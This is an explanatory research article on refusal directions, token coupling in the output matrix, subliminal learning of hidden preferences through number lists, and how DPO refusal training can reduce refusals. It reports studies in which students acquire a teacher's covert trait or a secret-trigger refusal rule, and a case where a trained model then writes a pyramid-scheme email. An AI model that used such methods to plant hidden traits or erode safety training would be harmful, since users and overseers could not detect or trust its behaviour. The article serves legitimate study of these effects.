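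The effect on the rest of the reply was weaker. At the larger dose, only 30% of the replies were refusals, about the same as when Kazei forced the opener without changing the hidden state. The push also made the model less accurate on 30 questions that it had originally answered correctly. Only 57% of the new replies were correct, and 30% gave a wrong answer.

Very different directions can raise the same opener. Kazei took one direction from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into a few active "features" out of many thousands. Kazei optimized another directly to make the openers likely. The feature's direction was 81 degrees from the classifier's, or nearly perpendicular. On 201 wrongly answered questions, a push with 0.3 times the hidden state's length produced an opener 35% of the time with the classifier's direction, 91% with the feature's and 100% with the optimized one.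 The optimized direction's top tokens were all forms of "as", whereas the classifier's direction also favored "there". As in the example with "maple", the choice of direction affects which other tokens rise.

In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding direction favored "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas". Very strong pushes made some replies start with phrases like "Formal announcements have not been made yet". Pushing the other way, by about six times the length of the model's vector, produced openings in Cyrillic script and the French word "conseille". These tokens are unrelated to refusal, but the push was so large that it probably gave the later layers inputs far from any they normally process.

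These results cover only refusals in which the model says it doesn't know something. Kazei did not test whether the same direction controls refusals of dangerous requests, and the top tokens would probably differ for a model that opens those refusals with "I'm sorry".

### How comparisons of token rows go wrong

A simple way to look for coupling is to check whether the row for "Sorry" overlaps with the rows for unrelated words, but even large overlaps can have no effect on the model's output.

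The main cause is a component that all rows share. Suppose we add (2, 2) to every row in the four-word example. The rows for "Sorry" and "Sure" become (3, 2) and (1, 2), and their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0.87. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Yet the push (2, 0) still takes "Sorry" to 67% and "Sure" to 1%, because all four logits have shifted by the same amount.

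Trained models do have such a component. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, cite earlier work that traces it to Adam, a standard training algorithm. In their own experiments with small models, the average row grew large at high learning rates. They also note that the average logit equals the dot product of the average row and the hidden state. Centering, which subtracts the average row from every row, therefore removes the shared shift. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) formally states that centering leaves the probabilities unchanged for any hidden state if the output layer has no separate bias term.

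Similarities between rows are only meaningful after centering. In the example, centering gives the same rows whether or not we first added (2, 2), and the similarity between "Sorry" and "Sure" is −0.78 in both cases. A ranking of tokens along a single direction, such as Kazei's list of "as" tokens, doesn't need centering, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the order and the gaps unchanged.

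Row length also affects which tokens move most. If one row is twice as long as another and both make the same angle with v, the longer row's logit moves twice as far. Tokens with long rows therefore tend to appear at the top and bottom of rankings for many directions, including random ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer rows, which may help explain the rare tokens at the far end of Kazei's ranking. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, so it is the right measure for checking whether two words are unusually aligned. Predicting a logit change requires the full dot product, because that is what the model uses.

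Common words can also mislead. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) shows the top tokens from a plain logit lens on vectors from several models. They include "We", "The" and "I" for Qwen, and "the" and a comma for Llama. After filtering, the lists contain topical words such as "Language" and "activations". "I" is also the usual first token of a refusal, but its appearance near the top of a list may only mean that the vector favors common ways to start a sentence.

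*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) repeats the logit lens after removing the one, four or eight directions that the output matrix amplifies most, and reports how common the top tokens are in ordinary text. A word that stays near the top after each removal is better evidence than one that appears only in the raw list.

### Refusal words against random words

A fair test of coupling compares refusal words with other words of similar row length. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair was a base model and the chat model its developer trained from it. Unlike Kazei, they studied harmful requests.

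They used a list of eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and a list of eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Applying the logit lens to a vector inside the model gives a score for refusal over compliance:

score = log Σ exp(logits of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance tokens)

Because the score is a difference, any shift shared by all logits cancels out. Each layer of these models adds two updates to the running total, one from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and then one from a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes the result. Weng and colleagues measured how much each update changed the score, and subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones. They then added up the positive differences over all layers, separately for attention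 and MLP updates, to get the total refusal writing of each.

They then repeated the calculation with 16 control vocabularies of the same size. Eight contained random tokens, and the other eight contained random tokens with about the same row lengths as the original tokens. Specificity is the total for the original lists divided by the median total for the controls, so a value of 1 means refusal words move no more than arbitrary words.

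| Updates | Specificity in base models | Specificity in chat models |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

In base models, a harmful request shifts the balance between refusal and compliance words about as much as it shifts the balance between random word lists. In chat models, the MLP updates shift the refusal balance about four times as much as the random one. This ratio, called specificity, was higher in the chat model for both kinds of update in all 18 pairs. If refusal shared its representation so heavily with the rest of the vocabulary that everything moved together, the ratio would have stayed near 1. The increase is the best available evidence that chat training makes the push toward refusal fairly selective.

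A ratio of 4.20 means that the typical control total was about a quarter of the refusal total. The total counts only increases, so a control score that rises by 1 in one layer and falls by 1 in the next adds 1 to the total without any lasting change. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a quarter of the refusal signal leaks into random words. Because the comparison uses the median of whole lists, it could also miss a few individual words whose scores closely track the score of "Sorry". A random list will seldom contain many capitalized words that can start a reply, so a list of sentence openers unrelated to refusing would have been a harder control.

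The base and chat models also received differently formatted prompts. To check whether this explained the difference, Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same text. The net MLP contribution to the refusal score was still larger in the chat model in all six pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it was 1.1 in the base model and 6.2 in the chat model. This check covered only the strength of the contribution, and the specificity figures come from the original prompts.

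The choice of refusal words can greatly change the measured contributions of attention and MLP updates. Weng and colleagues built alternative lists from the tokens most typical of each model's own refusals and helpful replies. For Qwen3-8B, replacing the original lists with eight tokens of each kind from the model's own replies raised the net contribution of attention from −1.9 to 7.7 and lowered the MLP contribution from 16.7 to 7.2, so attention contributed slightly more. In the other 11 combinations of model and word list that they tried, MLP updates contributed more. The general pattern is therefore fairly stable, but the size of each contribution for a given model can depend on the word list.

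### Small changes between likely words

The total distance a push moves the logits can be a badly misleading measure of its side effects. Suppose a borderline request gives "I" and "Here" a probability of about 50% each, with the remaining 0.1% shared among 100,000 other tokens. Raising the logit of "I" by 0.1 and lowering that of "Here" by 0.1 changes the split to about 55–45. Raising the logits of all the other tokens by 0.1 only increases their combined probability from 0.1% to 0.11%, yet this change is 50,000 times as large in squared distance.

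Xu shows that trained models have directions where this difference matters. Xu ranked the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the output matrix amplifies them, then changed the hidden state along the weakest 5% in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average moved the predicted probabilities several times as much. The two most likely tokens differ unusually strongly along these directions, though the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies there.

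Results for individual documents varied widely around the average. The total change in the prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu used web text and computer code rather than chat requests, so the result doesn't show that "I" and "Here" differ along weak directions. Still, it shows that barely moving the average logit doesn't make a steering method harmless. Researchers should compare the probabilities before and after steering, especially on requests where refusing and helping are both likely.

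### What the logit lens misses about causes

The logit lens skips every layer between a vector and the output matrix, and those layers can cancel the vector's contribution or change it. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* therefore compares lens readings with the effect of removing the component from the model.

Even just before the output matrix, a word at the top of the list may never appear in the text. One autoencoder feature that Kazei studied promotes "Sorry" and "Oops" and is active on 97% of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals, yet none of those refusals opened with an apology. Kazei pushed along this feature's direction at two doses, and none of the 60 replies began with "Sorry" or "Oops", although both doses were large enough for the "as" feature to produce a refusal opener every time. At the higher dose, 13 of 30 replies began with "There". The push rule explains this, because a token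 with a very low starting logit can gain more than other tokens and still end up below them.

The lens can also miss a real cause. In Qwen3-8B, attention made no positive net contribution to the refusal score with the original word lists. But when Weng and colleagues copied the attention updates of a few layers from the run on a harmful request into the run on a similar harmless one, refusals of harmless requests rose from 11 to 39 out of 100. Restoring the original MLP updates in selected later layers, while keeping the copied attention updates, reduced refusals to 14. Attention had evidently supplied information that later MLPs turned into refusal words. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the attention updates left the number of refusals unchanged at 29, so the route differs between models.

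The overlap between a refusal direction from the middle of the network and each token's row in the unembedding matrix gives only a first guess at which tokens' probabilities will change. To find out, a researcher has to add the refusal vector, run the remaining layers, and compare the probabilities of the whole vocabulary with those produced by adding a random vector of the same length.

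## Do unrelated tokens really become entangled?

The best-known example of a link between unrelated tokens, owls and three-digit numbers, comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one language model acquires another's preference from text that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on lists of numbers written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, but only if both models started from the same base model. The effect is real and fairly general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new training tasks studied, although results varied by animal. In a summarization task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

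Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that entangled tokens, which they attribute to the softmax bottleneck, help explain this. Their hypothesis has three steps:

1. A teacher that loves owls gives "owl" a higher probability, even while it is writing numbers.
2. This also raises the probability of numbers entangled with "owl", such as "087", so they turn up more often in the lists.
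3. Training on the lists raises the student's probability of "087", and with it the probability of "owl".

If this is right, "Sorry" could also have entangled tokens, and training a model on harmless text full of them might make it refuse more.

### From a number to an animal

To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, to tell Qwen-2.5 7B to love owls. They asked for its favorite animal and, among the answers less likely than "owl", found the number with the highest probability. They then reversed the test by telling the model to love a number. When the number was 087, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the five most likely answers. When it was 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

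Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions. Zur and colleagues also checked the lists earlier researchers had used for training. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's lists than in the others.

This is good evidence that some numbers and animals are linked in the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the output matrix links them. In the reversed test, the number is part of the prompt and passes through every layer before the model names an animal, so any of those layers could make the connection. An early reader of the post objected that it never tested the shared rows directly, and suggested comparing the rows for "owl" and "087", or asking the model to repeat "owl" and checking whether "087" gains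 more than other numbers at the same position.

The idea is harder to test on Qwen models because they split numbers into single digits, so "087" is three tokens and has no row of its own in the output matrix. Llama 3 models are better suited to the test because they have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

### How strong is the link in behavior?

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested all 1,110 of those number tokens with 18 animals, instead of only the most promising pairs. If entanglement works in both directions, the numbers that become likely when a model is prompted to love owls should also make "owl" likely when the model is prompted to love those numbers. The average correlation between the two effects was positive but small, at 0.109 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.085 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Correlations of that size explain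 about 1% of the variation.

In two small Qwen3 models, Velmurugan scored each number by the probability of all its digits in order. For three-digit numbers, the correlation was about −0.05 in both models. Averaging the score per digit and pooling numbers of different lengths gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, but these came from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers and disappeared when Velmurugan adjusted for length.

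Reports of very large effects often use ratios, which can make a tiny change look large. If an animal's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, it becomes a hundred times as likely, but the model will still almost never name it. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found that ratios also make rare tokens falsely seem especially prone to entanglement, because dividing by a low starting probability inflates the result. When they measured the absolute change instead, the share of variation explained by token frequency fell from 70% to 9%.

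Chauhan and Shah also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Prompting with a number raised the probability of the matching animal for 18 of 20 animals in the chat model but for only 1 of 20 in the base model. The two models' output matrices are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.979 between their patterns of row similarity. Similar rows are therefore not enough to produce the effect. The chat model may be better at following an instruction to love something.

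A small, informal experiment used the logit lens to look for the link inside the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. For each of ten animals, it took the five numbers whose logits rose most when the model was told to love that animal. It then measured how much the instruction raised each token's logit at each layer. This increase grew by an average of 0.18 per layer for the animals and 0.03 for the numbers. The experimenter called the slope for the numbers basically flat and came to doubt that entanglement explains subliminal learning.

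Those slopes are weak evidence either way. A number would show this pattern if its row overlapped with the push a sixth as much as the animal's row did. The work took one night, covered one small model, and relied on the assumption that number–animal pairs carry over between Llama models of different sizes. It also included no comparison with the slopes of unselected numbers.

In the same experiment, most numbers moved by similar amounts for any one animal. The top numbers for "peacock" all rose by about 9 logits, while even the best number for "octopus" fell slightly. When a model is already writing a list of numbers, a shift that all numbers share has almost no effect on which one it picks. Only differences in how much the numbers moved could affect the lists, and the selected numbers may just have been the upper end of ordinary variation.

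### Do linked tokens have similar rows?

Velmurugan also compared rows of the output matrix to test whether numbers with rows more like an animal's were better at making the model name that animal. The correlation, averaged across animals, was 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model. In the 70B model, more than half of the correlation remained when Velmurugan used the rows of other animals instead, so most of it was not specific to the animal. These comparisons used uncentered rows, which may have hidden some of the relationship.

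*The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025) reports an earlier test of 56 animals, in which the correlation between row similarity and the size of the effect was only 0.069. That test included one preselected number per animal and measured effects as ratios, so it is less informative than Velmurugan's.

To find where in the network the number comes to determine the answer, Velmurugan then ran the model on two prompts with different favorite numbers and copied the vector at the answer position from one run into the other. The measured effect would be 1 if the copied vector fully determined the animal scores. Halfway through the network, it was 0.04 in the 8B model and 0.77 in the 70B model. In the larger model, most of the number's effect is therefore already present in that vector 40 layers before the output matrix.

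The best evidence that overlapping rows can carry a preference comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). Madl trained a teacher, based on Pythia-410M, to favor a single word such as "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on random text for every token except "seven". The student's probability of "seven" still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%.

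The tokens that rose most along with "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six", whose rows are similar to its own. When Madl made the student's row for "seven" perpendicular to those of its closest neighbors, the probability of "seven" fell below 0.1%. Making the row perpendicular to random directions instead had no effect. After the first edit, the student could still learn "seven" from direct training, so the edit had not simply disabled the word.

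Making the row perpendicular to its neighbors also shortens it, which alone could make "seven" less likely. Madl therefore ran another test that left the row unchanged. Excluding the 100 closest neighbors from training, as well as "seven" itself, cut the final probability from 49% to 3%, while excluding 100 random tokens of similar frequency left it at 49%. The push rule predicts this result when training moves the hidden state toward "eight" and "nine".

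But "seven" and "eight" are related words, and the neighbors of "owl" included "eagle" and other spellings of "owl". These links more likely come from the words' similar uses than from the softmax bottleneck, which is Madl's explanation. Under a simple version of that explanation, models with more dimensions per token should show weaker transfer because their tokens are less crowded. But in the Pythia family, transfer tended to grow with model size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-270M, which had the fewest dimensions per token, showed the least transfer.

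### What carries a preference through number lists?

The original subliminal learning experiments contained evidence against the three-step account. Shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's responses sharply reduced transfer, even though it kept the total count of every number the same. If a surplus of "087" were enough to teach a love of owls, the shuffled lists should have worked about as well, so the order and context of the numbers matter.

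Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, tested the account more directly. They removed the entangled numbers from the training lists, and the preference still transferred. It also transferred when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. This is a problem for Zur and colleagues' version, in which unlikely tokens such as "087" enter the data because the teacher samples about 30,000 numbers at random.

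Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to what they call divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different favorite animals would write different tokens. These make up about 5% to 18% of the positions in a list. Training only on those positions was typically enough to transfer the preference, while training on all the others transferred little or nothing. Training a single early layer of the student, far from the output matrix, was also enough.

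Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not why a teacher's love of owls changes its choice at those positions. Entanglement could decide some of those choices when two numbers are almost equally likely. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, which studies a preference for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions, gives some support for combining the two explanations. In Qwen2.5-7B, excluding divergence tokens from training cut the transfer to a quarter, and the geometry of entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

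Zur and colleagues partly blocked transfer in GPT-4.1 nano by allowing only tokens with a probability above 5% into the number lists. The success rate for "owl" fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to contribute. But the threshold doesn't isolate the entangled tokens. When a model chooses among hundreds of numbers, most have a probability below 5%, so the filter also removes much other information.

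The training method matters as well. Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of its matrices. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

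In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. Their Qwen student named wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

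Transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. A rank-32 student named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 20% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Most of the effect for cats and eagles came from the LoRA corrections at one word of the training prompt, "Qwen". These corrections changed only the attention and feed-forward layers, so the rows of the output matrix stayed fixed. Fixed rows could still pass on a preference, as they did in Madl's experiments, but they don't alone explain why transfer depended so strongly on rank or on the word "Qwen".

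That paper's title probably overstates its finding. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) got stronger transfer by training only the student's embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors. This also produced transfer in models that had shown none under the usual LoRA setup. They also recovered the teacher's hidden instruction from number lists by searching for a system prompt that made the lists more likely. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The lists as a whole therefore carry information about the teacher's prompt, and a student might learn something equivalent to that prompt without any special link between "owl" and one number.

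Other explanations also put the main cause in the hidden layers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes transfer to a single vector that the student learns from the teacher's data. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) studies toy networks that had to store 20 features in 5 dimensions. A student could learn a feature that its training left out only when the teacher's features shared dimensions. Sharing may therefore matter for subliminal learning even if it is not between rows of the output matrix.

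The link between numbers and animals also does not match the pattern of subliminal learning across models. Llama-3.1-8B shows a weak link when prompted, yet Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5-7B does show subliminal learning, although it has no single token for "087".

The evidence supports the claims that some animals and numbers have a weak statistical link, at least in Llama's chat models, and that overlapping output rows can carry a preference between related words. It does not support the stronger claim that "owl" and "087" have overlapping rows that carry a preference through number lists. Madl found that output rows played a small role when the lists carried a preference for a digit. The student's probability for the favorite digit rose from 0.015% to 1.7%, and editing that digit's row removed the increase. But the digit's closest neighbors were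 nearly all other numbers, so this was also a link between related tokens.

### The same tests with a refusal opener

Each of these experiments has a version for refusals.

| Experiment so far | Version for refusals | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a model to love owls and see which numbers become likely | Give it a request it refuses and see which unrelated tokens gain most | A similar request that it answers |
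| Tell it to love 087 and ask for its favorite animal | Tell it to love a linked token and give it borderline requests | Many other tokens of the same kind |
| Turn the row for "seven" away from its neighbors | Turn the row for "Sorry" away from the rows of linked tokens | An equal edit against random directions |
| Train a student on an owl-loving teacher's numbers | Train it on numbers from a teacher that refuses too much | Numbers from a neutral teacher |

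Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for a refusal opener. The first would be the easiest to run, since it needs only a few hundred prompts. To avoid mistaking chance variation for a link, a researcher should choose the linked tokens on one set of requests and test them on another. Control words matched by row length, like those Weng and colleagues used, would suit this test.

Refusal openers are harder to test than "owl", which is a single answer to a single question. In the model that Howard and colleagues studied, 87 of 91 refusals of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". The first token, "I", is not specific to refusals, and the more distinctive "sorry" comes third, after the model has already started to apologize. A good test would therefore measure both the first generation step and the probability of the whole phrase.

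Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 of these refusals. At the position where the model wrote "sorry", the word first reached the top of the ranking in layers 22 and 23. But they tracked only words that appeared in the refusals, so the result doesn't show whether any unrelated tokens rose too.

The training test needs a teacher that refuses too much but still writes numbers. A researcher could tell the teacher to refuse only questions about one topic, such as medicine, then check whether the student refuses those questions more often. Given Nief and colleagues' results, the test should cover several LoRA ranks and full training, and use the same system prompt during training and evaluation.

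Two of Madl's results come close to involving refusals. In OLMo-2 1B, the words that chat training raised most included "always", "often" and "avoid", the last of which Madl classes as a soft refusal. Turning a word's row away from its neighbors removed nearly all of the gain, while a random edit did not. However, "avoid" is common in ordinary advice and seldom opens a refusal.

For the other result, Madl trained teachers to refuse requests marked "restricted" unless a secret trigger was present. Students learned this rule almost perfectly, even though their training excluded the words that signal acceptance or refusal. They learned all of it from training the layers below the output matrix, but almost none of it from training the output matrix alone. The requests were harmless and the "restricted" label was artificial, so ordinary safety refusals may work differently. But if they work the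 same way, a model could pass on its rule for when to refuse without relying on tokens entangled with "Sorry".

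## Why can training a model to refuse make it refuse less?

Developers often teach a model to refuse by training it to prefer one reply over another in pairs of replies. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used this method solely to make models refuse dangerous requests, and one model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In most of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Training widened the gap in probability between the two refusals but made both less likely, and harmful answers became more likely.

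### Preference training rewards a gap

The method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt, a preferred reply y⁺ and a dispreferred reply y⁻. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training, known as the reference model, and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺) / P(y⁻)) − log (P_ref(y⁺) / P_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant that Razin and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose the preferred reply starts at 10% and the dispreferred one at 5%, and training takes them to 1% and 0.1%. The ratio grows from 2 to 10, so the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.616. But the combined probability of the two replies has dropped from 15% to 1.1%, and the loss is the same whichever other replies gained those 13.9 percentage points.

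Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred replies falls even though the training loss improves. Several groups had already noticed it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists it among the method's known problems. The displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as the same refusal in other words, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse replies, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

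### How a word with the opposite meaning can gain

A made-up model with two dimensions and three tokens shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer trains it to prefer "No" over "Never".

| Token | Token row | Logit at h = (2, 1) | Probability | Logit at h = (2, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (1, 0) | 2 | 67% | 2 | 47% |
| "Never" | (1, −1) | 1 | 24% | 0 | 6% |
| "Yes" | (−1, 2) | 0 | 9% | 2 | 47% |

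The fastest way to widen the margin of "No" over "Never" by moving h is to push it along the row for "No" minus the row for "Never", which is (0, 1). Moving h from (2, 1) to (2, 2) raises the margin from 1 to 2, as intended. But the row for "No" is perpendicular to this push, so the logit for "No" stays at 2. The row for "Yes" overlaps strongly with the push, so the logit for "Yes" rises to 2 and "Yes" becomes as likely as "No".

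Razin and colleagues prove a general version for replies of one token. Write w₊ and w₋ for the rows of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. Their second theorem covers every other token z:

rate of change of log P(z) = g [ w_z · (w₊ − w₋) + c ]

The factor g is positive, and c is the same for all these tokens. This is the push rule with v = w₊ − w₋, so the tokens whose rows align best with the difference gain the most. Their first theorem concerns the preferred token itself. Its log-probability rises less, or falls faster, the larger this sum is:

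w₊ · w₋ + Σ_z P(z) w_z · (w₊ − w₋)

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar rows, and the second is large when other tokens that are already likely align with the push. In the example, the sum starts at 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 1.18 and rises to 1.94 by the end as "Yes" becomes more likely. The probability of "No" therefore rises slightly over the first tenth of the move, from 66.5% to 66.7%, and starts to fall only once "Yes" has enough probability.

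The first term includes the component that all rows share, which has no effect on probabilities, but other terms in the full formula cancel it. The terms that come from moving h sum to (w₊ − w̄) · (w₊ − w₋), where w̄ is the average of the rows, weighted by probability.

Training changes the output matrix as well as h. A DPO step adds a multiple of h to the row for "No" and subtracts the same amount from the row for "Never". On this prompt, that change can only make "No" more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed, the preferred token's probability never falls. They use this result to argue against Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation, a "squeezing effect" in which pushing down one reply moves most of its probability to tokens that are already likely. That analysis kept h fixed, and in that setting the upward push on the preferred token always offsets the squeezing.

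The example above changes only h. If the rows also trained, at the same rate as h, "No" would gain at first. In a real model, many layers of weights determine h, so which of the two effects is larger has to be measured.

### One-word answers in three models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement, such as one claiming that the ends justify the means. They first trained the model briefly on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

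| Model | Preference trained | Largest fall of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained along the way | Largest gain after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | "yes" and "Yes" after a space | "Yes" after a space, +60 points |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" | "No" after a space, +44 points |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 77% | "yes" and "Yes" after a space | "Yes", +71 points |
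| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" | "No", +84 points |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | "yes" | "yes" after a space, +69 points |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" | "Sure", +86 points |

These models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. When the two trained words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word. When the two trained words were similar, such as "No" and "Never", words with a different or opposite meaning gained probability.

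However, those gains were temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had risen by 40 points after five steps of training "No" over "Never", but by step 25, "no" and "No" after a space had about 99% of the probability. In Gemma-2B, "No" ended far above its starting level after temporarily falling from 65% to 44%. After 100 steps, no word of opposite meaning was among the top gainers in any of the six settings. The early phase may still be more relevant, since developers often show a model each preference pair only once.

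The supervised round also mattered. When Razin and colleagues skipped it, the preferred token's probability still fell at some point in every setting, but words that differed in meaning from the preferred one gained a lot of probability only in Gemma-2B. In seven of the ten runs that trained Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability after five steps, with an average rise of 40 percentage points.

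In most of these runs, the probability went to yes-or-no words and their spellings, though displacement can also favor an unrelated word. Razin and colleagues list the three tokens that gained most at various steps, and some lists include unrelated tokens such as "balenciaga", "kshake" and "Arkhiv". Such tokens made the list only because almost everything else had fallen. "balenciaga" gained about 2 × 10⁻²², and the average change for "Arkhiv" was slightly negative. The main exception came from Gemma-2B without the supervised round, where "Something" was a top gainer in four of nine runs after five steps, with an average rise of 33 points. It had dropped out of the top three by step 25.

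The output rows fit this explanation. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the rows for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the "No" row and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. A push along that difference therefore changes the logit of "No" very little. The perpendicular component was longer in all six settings, though only slightly for "Sure" and "Yes" in Llama-3-8B (0.71 against 0.67).

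### When both replies are refusals

For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues took 435 dangerous requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that a model should refuse, and used 85% of them for training. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuse most such requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it was marked as the preferred one. If both or neither were refusals, a separate reward model chose between them.

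For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. After one pass of DPO over the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate on them dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The average log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 59.2 in Gemma and 48.1 in Llama.

Choosing the preferred refusal at random, instead of with a reward model, led to similar results. This makes it less likely that refusals fell because the reward model, a general measure of quality, gave higher scores to the more accommodating refusals and so trained the model to be accommodating. The high learning rate is a more plausible contributor. Razin and colleagues tried five values and used the largest that still lowered the loss, and a lower one might have caused less damage.

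In one example, a user asks Llama for an email that recruits retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred reply starts "I cannot write an email", and the dispreferred one starts "I can't help you". Both are refusals, so the pair gives the model little information about whether to refuse, and after training the model writes the email.

Both replies start with "I", so the probability of "I" appears in both P(y⁺) and P(y⁻) and cancels out of their ratio. The loss for this pair therefore doesn't depend on how likely the model is to start with "I". In a similar example from Gemma, both refusals start with "I cannot provide", and the probabilities of all three words cancel. DPO on such pairs doesn't directly train the refusal opener, so if changes elsewhere in the network make the opener less likely, the loss for those pairs doesn't correct it.

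Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs with two refusals and pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. The drop with non-refusals has a simpler possible explanation than displacement, because the model is being trained to prefer a reply that complies. The pairs with two refusals are better evidence for displacement, because neither reply contains anything harmful for the model to imitate.

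### Output rows and hidden states in longer replies

Likelihood displacement has two sources when replies are several tokens long. One is the difference between two output rows at the first position where the replies diverge. The text before that position is the same in both replies, so the hidden state is too. In the pyramid scheme example, this is roughly where one reply continues with "cannot" and the other with "can't". Moving the shared hidden state along the difference between the rows for those two tokens can make other words more likely, just as "Yes" became more likely in the three-token example.

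After that position, the replies have separate hidden states, but training on one can still change the probability of the other because the same output matrix scores tokens at every position. Both refusals of the pyramid scheme end with the question "Is there something else I can help you with?", so the model probably has similar hidden states at matching points in the question. Because of this similarity, lowering the question's probability in the dispreferred reply also lowers it in the preferred reply.

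The third theorem adds up these effects. The log-probability of the preferred reply falls faster the larger this quantity is:

Σ α⁻ (h₊ · h₋) − Σ α⁺ (h₊ · h₊)

The first sum pairs every position in the preferred reply with every position in the dispreferred reply. The second covers all pairs of positions within the preferred reply. Each coefficient α lies between −2 and 2 and measures how similar the desired changes in token probabilities are at the two positions. For example, it is positive when both positions have the same next word. Across three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

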